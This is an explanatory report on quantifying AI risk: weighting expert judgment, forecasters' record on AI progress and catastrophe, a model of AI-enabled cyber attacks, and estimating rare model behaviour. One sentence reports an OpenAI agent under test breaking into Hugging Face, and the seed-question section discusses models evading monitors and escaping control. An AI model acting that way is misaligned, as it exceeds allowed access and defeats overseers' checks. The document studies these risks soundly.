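2N·I(s, p) = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

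where N is the number of seed questions. For A, the sum is 0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.25 ln 0.56 + 0.25 ln 5, or about 0.41. Multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 16.4.

The *calibration score* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large through bad luck. With enough questions, 2N·I(s, p) for such an expert follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares add up to 1, so any three fix the fourth). Expert A's result of 16.4 gives a score of about 0.001. If 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values fall in expert B's four intervals, B's result is only 0.9 and the score is 0.83.

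Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an *information score*. The analyst sets a range for each question that covers all the experts' numbers and the true value, if known, with some room at both ends. If an interval covers a share rₖ of that range, the expert's information on the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

On a question with a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 20, 40 and 60 gets an information score of 0.56, and one who gives 38, 40 and 42 gets 2.58. These scores assume a uniform background distribution. For quantities that span several powers of ten, analysts use the logarithms of the values. An expert's overall information score is the average over the questions.

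An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score. If A's answers are typically as narrow as 38, 40 and 42 and B's as wide as 20, 40 and 60, A's weight is 0.0009 × 2.58, or 0.0024, and B's is 0.83 × 0.56, or 0.46, which is nearly 200 times as much. A's ranges are ten times narrower than B's, but that makes A's information score less than five times as high, which is too little to offset a calibration score about 900 times lower.

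Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off also ensures that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they really believe. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead, like averaging two hurricane models' 1-in-200 losses, is easier but gives ranges that are too narrow.

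### Asking about the ice sheets

Scientists have used the classical model for volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food poisoning. It helped officials make decisions for more than twenty years during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which began in 1995. The closest parallel to AI risk may be the melting of the ice sheets, because nobody has measured an ice sheet collapsing and computer models disagreed about how fast one could collapse.

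In 2018 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked a panel of experts how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea levels. With 2°C of warming, the combined estimate for 2100 had a median of 26 cm and a 95% quantile of 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. Including melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater brought the upper end of the total above two metres, and the team advised coastal planners to take such a rise seriously.

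The experts also estimated how the processes were linked, for instance whether rapid melting in one place would make it more likely in another. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%, so asking about each ice sheet separately and then assuming independence would have understated the danger.

The final figures may hide how much the weights depended on the choice of seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, recalculated the weights of 20 experts for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 from the 16 seed questions. Twelve experts never received any weight. Seven of the other eight received all of it with some sets and none with others, so replacing three seed questions could have changed which expert determined the estimate.

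### Whether weighting experts improves the answers

Researchers can't yet check the answers to most target questions, such as the sea level in 2100, so they test the weighting on seed questions they held back when setting the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used about 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and the rest to score the result, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies, performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance less than once in a million tries.

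Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On hidden seed questions, equal weighting was somewhat better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weighting gave about twice as much information in the 33 earlier studies. Someone planning for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted range, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the disaster. The advantage also depended on having at least one good expert. Of the 516 experts in the 49 studies, only 133 were calibrated well enough to pass a conventional statistical test at the 5% level.

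Another test suggests that good experts are not just lucky. In each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel's experts, creating imaginary experts with mixed answers, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the studies. If experts differed only by luck, that would have happened in two or three.

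Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weighting. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the rest, and used those weights to predict the removed answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used a similar test on 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two methods.

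Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. A missing head would also get 32%. The objection is sound, though it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result the bias explains. Cooke also invented the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, but the data are public, so other researchers can check them.

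A more important limit is that all these tests use seed questions both to set the weights and to check them. A hidden question about last year's ice loss closely resembles the questions that set the weights, but a question about 2100 does not. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) write that a main assumption of the method is that skill on the seeds predicts skill on the target. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities were linked.

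### How forecasters have done on AI

Some forecasts about AI can now be scored. In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

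| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. The forecasters were too optimistic about clean technology, for example, and expected machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast,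 but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Its members have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks AI would complete with 80% reliability by December, measured by the time a human expert would need. The group medians were between three and four hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports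 that a model passed three hours before the survey ended.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions, by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

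Crowds of forecasters are normally well calibrated. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts that generally matched how often the events happened, though with consistent bias in some highly consequential areas. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly where methods that work elsewhere seem to break down. Using AI systems as forecasters has not solved this problem, although they are now roughly level with top human forecasters on ordinary questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 both humans and machines gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

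Not every group was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact for two of five AI benchmarks, slightly too high for one and too low for two. They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Their 80% ranges contained the actual result at least 80% of the time for most of the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

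### How far the estimates of catastrophe differ

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%. The median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The organisers had rewarded participants for persuading each other, but months of argument changed few minds. In a later exercise, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The discussion step of the IDEA protocol can clear up misunderstandings, but these participants still disagreed even though they understood each other's views.

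In 2026, LEAP's experts answered questions about a catastrophe of the same size, this time with the speed of AI improvement specified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

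People who build AI often give higher figures for worse outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". An analyst can't average these figures, because they refer to different outcomes and most have no time frame. None of them came from the procedures described above. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of threats to civilisation, found that researchers often repeated weak ones even when sounder ones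 existed, and recommended more structured elicitation.

### Whether past accuracy can settle the disagreement

Giving more weight to the tournament participants who forecast best would hardly change the result. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Similarly, Epoch AI found that among its 421 forecasters, those who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

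If accurate forecasters are spread evenly between optimists and pessimists, weighting by accuracy will give about the same answer as not weighting. The most accurate forecasters might still judge catastrophe better, for some reason that can't be seen from a correlation in one tournament.

The choice of seeds matters more. Suppose an analyst combines the tournament's two estimates, 12% from the specialists and 2% from the superforecasters, and weights each group by the probability it gave to what happened. (Cooke's score needs ranges of values, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no forecasts.) The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the analyst might weight them equally and get 7%. If the analyst uses only the four AI results and treats them as independent, the product of the specialists' probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters', and the combined estimate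 is almost 12%. But the four results were hardly independent, since faster progress in AI raised all of them. Treating them as a single question, with each group's average probability, gives about 9%, and the analyst could defend any of the three figures.

The specialists' better record on AI benchmarks is a good reason to trust them more about how capable AI will become, but the risk of catastrophe also depends on what people use AI for, whether safeguards work and how governments respond. LEAP's median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If these were the only possibilities, an expert who accepted both estimates and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% would raise the risk to 6.8%. Even this very large change in the capabilities forecast would less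 than double the estimate, while the worried and sceptical groups' estimates were more than a hundredfold apart.

### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane rank seeds by how close they are to the target. The best seeds are predictions about the same subject that the analyst can check soon after the interviews. Predictions about a neighbouring subject are acceptable, as are past facts about the same subject that the experts don't know. Past facts about a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

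For misuse, good seed questions already exist. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid, and the FBI's figures will give the actual total. An analyst could also ask how many firms a particular criminal group will break into next quarter, or how long those firms will take to notice. For the failure of a shared system, experts could estimate the longest outage at each large AI provider or the share of its customers who lose service. Providers' unpublished logs would supply useful seed questions about past events, as the Dutch authorities' confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks could for a study of food poisoning.

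For loss of control, no seed questions closely resemble the target question. Experts could predict how often a new model will evade a monitor in a specified test, which requires knowledge of models and tests. The target question also requires them to judge whether people could recover from a real escape, and an expert who is excellent at predicting test results may have no special insight into that.

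The target question also has to be in the same form as the seed questions. Good calibration on ranges for outage lengths doesn't show that an expert can judge probabilities of one in a thousand. By the 3/T reasoning, an analyst would need to see the expert give a 0.1% chance to about 3,000 independent events, none of which then happened, to be 95% confident that such events are no more common than the expert thinks. No panel answers that many questions. Analysts can partly avoid this problem by asking about steps with ordinary probabilities and multiplying those probabilities in an event tree. But the experts then have to estimate how the steps are linked, and Hanea and Nane's evidence on how well experts do this is discouraging.

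Cooke's method also assumes that an expert's skill is the same on the seed questions as on the target. The shuffling test supports this assumption for questions answered in the same study, but it is less safe over years in which forecasters are learning from their mistakes. Todd noticed that progress had sped up after 2024, changed method and became more accurate, so a score based on the earlier forecasts would now understate Todd's skill. A forecaster who had always expected fast progress would have a high score, and would keep it for a while even if progress suddenly slowed.

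More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about catastrophe. That would be a fairer test than one year of benchmarks. Until then, an analyst could weight experts by their seed scores on the steps that have good seeds, such as the length of outages, and equally on the rest. For the chance of catastrophe itself, publishing the worried and sceptical estimates separately would be more honest than publishing their average, since neither group believes the average of 20% and 0.12%.

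## A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Experts whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ a hundredfold may still give similar estimates for one step of an ordinary cyber attack. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, used experts' estimates for such steps to work out how much AI adds to the cost of cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates the uplift for each, which is the expected yearly loss with AI minus the expected yearly loss without it.

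Cybercrime existed before AI, so the modellers had some records for estimating losses without AI. They had almost none for estimating losses with AI, so they used AI systems' scores on hacking tests and asked experts what those scores would mean for crime.

### Four factors

All nine models use the same formula:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

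AI could affect each factor separately. It might bring in new criminals, let each criminal attack more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack cost the victim more.

The modellers defined a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 possible combinations of their example categories in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To get down to nine scenarios, the modellers favoured attacks that had often happened before, dropped unrealistic ones (hobbyists rarely attack power grids, for example) and kept those in which they expected AI to make a difference.

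### What ransomware costs without AI

The technical report sets out one of the models in full. In this model, groups of about ten professional criminals break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data and encrypt the originals. They then demand money for the decryption key and for keeping the data private.

Nobody keeps a register of such groups, so the modellers estimated how many there are. They assumed that the main ransomware operations had about 700 partners, 200 of them groups of this size. They guessed that 40% of the 200 attacked firms like these, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This gives an estimate of about ten groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

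The modellers estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. They got 150 from the criminals' working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay together. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

An attempt succeeds only if the criminals complete nine uncertain steps, from getting in (60%) to the final encryption (80%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked, and their product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. With damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

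10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

As a check, the modellers scaled up the model's ransom estimate to cover all ransomware criminals and got $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found $813 million of ransom payments in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. The model matches past cases less well on the number of successful attacks. Those cases suggested three or four per criminal per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, whereas the model gives each group 200 × 0.064, or about 13.

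An error of that size is unsurprising, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. The error affects the dollar total more than the uplift. If the estimated number of attempts is too low by a factor of three both with and without AI, the error cancels when one total is divided by the other.

### From test scores to crime

The modellers used two tests. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers matched each factor to the more relevant test. For example, they used BountyBench to estimate the chance of getting in and the numbers of groups and attempts, and Cybench to estimate the chance of spreading through the victim's network, the recovery cost and the ransom. Murray and colleagues admit that neither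 test has much to do with negotiating a ransom.

The researchers asked experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor if criminals had full use of that AI. They asked this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. With ten factors, each expert had to give about 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the modellers knew of came from an OpenAI system that had solved five of the 47 tasks. The modellers ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113, so the modellers found the largest number of easiest tasks whose ranks add up to no more than 113, which was 14 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although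 it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

The modellers compared the no-AI baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best AI available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the OpenAI system scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was a future AI that had *saturated* both tests, meaning it could solve practically all the tasks.

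### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Even if all nine steps became certain, the chance of success would rise only about 16-fold from 6.4%, but the model has no upper limit on the number of criminals.

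The experts also disagreed. Some thought AI would let new groups enter the ransomware business, while others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier. The ransomware operation LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang needs a reputation before victims take its threats seriously. AI could speed up the slowest technical work, but a group that attacked more often might attract police attention. Several experts doubted that AI would raise ransoms much, because criminals already base them on what the victim can afford.

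An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should be less certain of it. To test this, the modellers correlated each expert's distance from the group average with the width of that expert's ranges. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts took much more account of disagreement than others. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. The modellers nevertheless gave all nine experts equal weight and did not use seed questions to check which were well calibrated.

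The process takes weeks or months, so the human experts made estimates for only the small-firm ransomware model. For the other eight, the modellers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates while playing five different specialists, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both groups estimated the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each half the human estimates, the expected loss would be an eighth as large. The human experts predicted much larger increases in the total expected loss, in places by more than a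 factor of ten.

Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was wrong. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues report that the simulated estimates barely changed when they switched between two similar tests, and that they closely followed those of one of two human groups. These results show that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were the same AI given different descriptions.

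Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, are cautiously optimistic about simulated panels because language models have been well calibrated on some other forecasting tasks and people can inspect and challenge the models' reasoning. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI report.) But skill at other forecasting tasks may not carry over to forecasting AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated.

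### Combining the estimates

The modellers joined the factors in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. The test scores are at the top, with arrows to the factors they inform. Once an analyst enters the scores, the network gives a distribution for each factor and for the total. The chance that an attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

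where s₁ to sₙ are the steps and B is the relevant test score. An attack that has completed one step must have completed all the earlier ones, so experts need to condition only on the step before. In some of the models, criminals can try two methods for the same step. If the methods work independently 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 44%.

Each expert gave ranges, which the modellers turned into probability curves. For quantities, they used the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest possible. If the lowest, most likely and highest numbers of ransomware groups were 1, 10 and 40, the mean would be 13.5. Multiplying only the most likely values, as in the $102 million baseline, can therefore understate the expected loss.

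A *Monte Carlo* simulation then combines the curves. In each of 100,000 rounds, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round avoids mixing one expert's pessimistic estimates with another's optimistic ones. The results show how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, but not how much losses would vary from year to year.

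### Results for ransomware

The table gives the most likely values for the small-firm model, with 90% ranges in brackets. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Both tests saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
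| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65 million (0.3–1.5) | $0.70 million (0.28–1.84) | $0.76 million (0.38–1.53) |
| Expected annual loss | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–2.9 billion) |

The first figure in the last row is not directly comparable with the others. The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million for the AI of October 2025 is the peak of a very lopsided simulated distribution, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way as the baseline gives about $258 million for the AI of October 2025 and $590 million for AI that had saturated both tests, or about two and a half times and nearly six times the baseline.

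The ranges are very wide. For the AI of October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and most of that range overlaps with the range for the more capable AI. The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent in places. For example, they gave victims a slightly lower chance of paying if the criminals had the more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could.

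### Results across the nine models

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine models.

| Attacker | Crime | Expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) | Higher |
| One to three people | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher | Not higher |
| One to three people | Stealing and selling access to networks | Higher | Higher |
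| About ten professionals | Overloading a company's online services | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against small firms | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against large firms | Lower | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher | Higher |
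| Top state cyber unit | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Lower | Not higher |

With AI that saturated both tests, expected losses rose significantly further and, in almost every model, became more uncertain. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor drove the increases in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The modellers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let criminals move up to better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and mixed results for electricity companies.

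Access to AI probably does not make skilled spies less dangerous, since they could decline to use it. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead such attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause for the lower risk estimates. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline with a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives limits of 5 and 18, the mean falls to 11.2. The expected loss can therefore fall even when the most likely value is raised to reflect AI's help to the attacker.

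The same effect lowered individual factors in several other models, but increases elsewhere in those models outweighed it. The modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help set priorities. Using the results to set priorities also requires caution, because this flaw affects some models more than others and could change their order.

### What the models leave out

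Networks like these normally include a "leak", a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route missing from the diagram. The modellers set it to zero for simplicity. In the example of two methods that together work 44% of the time, a 10% leak would raise the chance of success to about 50%. The omission matters more where the modellers split a step into named methods, because attackers will look for one that defenders have not listed. Where experts instead estimated a whole step, such as getting in by any means, they could allow for unlisted methods themselves.

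The models also leave out most links between factors. For example, they don't include the link between profit and the number of attackers, though more criminals would probably attempt attacks if they became more profitable. Suppose AI is equally likely to be useful to criminals or not, and each group makes one attempt. If AI is useful, 30 groups attack and 15% of attempts succeed. If not, ten groups attack and 5% succeed. Multiplying the averages, 20 groups and 10%, gives two successes, but the true average is (30 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.05)/2, or 2.5. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers explains that mathematical tools for adding such links exist but would require experts to estimate more numbers.

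Attacks can also be linked, for instance by a flaw in software that many victims use. The models estimate only the average loss, so they can't give a 1-in-200 loss as the insurers' cyber models can.

The model also leaves out extreme losses, because experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack and the PERT curve stops at a fixed maximum. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spread from the victim to its customers and cost $10 billion. At the baseline rate of 128 successes a year, this would happen about once in 78 years, so recent records would probably contain no example. Yet it would add $1 million to the average cost of a success, more than doubling the damage in the model. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

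The modellers favoured familiar crimes when choosing scenarios, arguing that new kinds of attack would be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. They may be right about the average loss, but new kinds of attack did appear, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent under test. None of the nine models includes an attack without a human attacker.

Most of these omissions make the estimates too low, but some make them too high. The modellers assumed that every criminal in a scenario has full use of the AI, that developers' safeguards fail and that defenders don't improve. They justify the last assumption by saying that they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

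### Checking the model against 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's best models were solving essentially all the Cybench tasks the company gave them. The experts gave no estimates beyond the hardest task, so an AI that can barely solve that task gets the same risk estimate as a far more capable one. To distinguish their risks, the modellers would have to find a harder test and ask the experts for new estimates.

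Saturating Cybench alone makes little difference to the small-firm ransomware estimate. Moving only the factors matched to Cybench to their saturated values raises the product of the simulated experts' most likely values by about 7%. The factors matched to BountyBench account for nearly all the rest of the increase from $258 million to $590 million, but it is less clear how well current AI systems perform on that test. In late 2025, BountyBench's public leaderboard still lacked results for the newest models, and the modellers thought this probably made their estimate for current AI too low.

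The method paper predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more steal-and-encrypt ransomware attacks, enough for companies that track cybercriminals to notice. But the simulated experts' most likely number of attempts rises only from 200 without AI to 250. That increase would be hard to notice, given that total ransom payments fell by 36% in 2024 alone, when police disrupted LockBit. The prediction would be easier to test if the paper specified how large the increase should be and who would measure it.

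Losses so far have not clearly followed the model. Chainalysis counted about $820 million of ransom payments in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, while the number of victims that criminals claimed rose by about half. The simulated experts' most likely values imply that the AI of October 2025 would raise attempts by 29% and nearly triple ransom income in the small-firm scenario. The rise in claimed victims is consistent with an increase in attempts, but the flat payments don't fit the predicted growth in ransom income.

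This is only weak evidence against the model. The payments cover victims of every size, and the AI became available only during 2025. The model also describes what would happen if every criminal made full use of that AI. The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related cybercrime losses in 2025 is also inconclusive, because one year's total can't show a trend and includes many kinds of fraud outside the nine models. A better test would follow the same criminal groups before and after they adopted AI. The modellers would prefer to publish predictions before controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

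### What the EU asks developers to estimate

Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SaferAI designed its method with all four in mind but has tested it in depth only on cyber offence.

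Under the code, a developer may estimate a risk in numbers, with a range of probabilities and a range of damages in euros, or in words, by calling it "moderate" or describing it as unlikely with a high impact. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

As of December 2026, no large developer appears to have published an expected annual loss, or a yearly probability of catastrophe, for one of its models. Developers' safety frameworks mostly list the safeguards they will add when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Murray and colleagues contrast this with American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

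Outside researchers have published a comparable figure for biology in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% without further advances in AI. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The extra 1.2 percentage points correspond to an average of 1,200 deaths a year, which a regulator could compare with a limit. Like SaferAI's figures, this estimate depends on experts' opinions of what a test score would mean outside the test.

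## Estimating rare AI behaviour from tests and near misses

A developer can estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous answers by running it and counting them, rather than by asking experts, but rare behaviour hardly ever appears in such a count. If 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% per query. A true rate of one in a million would almost certainly go unnoticed in that test, yet it would mean 1,000 dangerous answers in every billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that models in public use answer billions of queries a day, and they use extreme value theory to try to forecast the rare answers from small tests.

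### Predicting the largest values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood of each year. Its central theorem is that, for many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of curve, whatever the ordinary values look like. A flood engineer can therefore ignore ordinary days and fit a curve to the highest floods.

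Suppose a river's 10-year flood is 3 metres high and its 100-year flood is 4 metres. With the Gumbel type of curve, each tenfold increase in the return period adds about the same height, so the 1,000-year flood would be about 5 metres. With the Fréchet type, each increase is larger than the last, while with the Weibull type the increases shrink and the flood height approaches a maximum. All three types often fit a few decades of records, so the engineer has to assume which one applies, much as seismologists assume that the Gutenberg–Richter rule continues beyond their data.

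### From a thousand queries to ninety thousand

A single answer is either dangerous or not, which gives a statistician little to extrapolate from. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Even when a test produces no dangerous answers, it gives an elicitation probability for each query, and the highest ones indicate how close the model came to answering dangerously.

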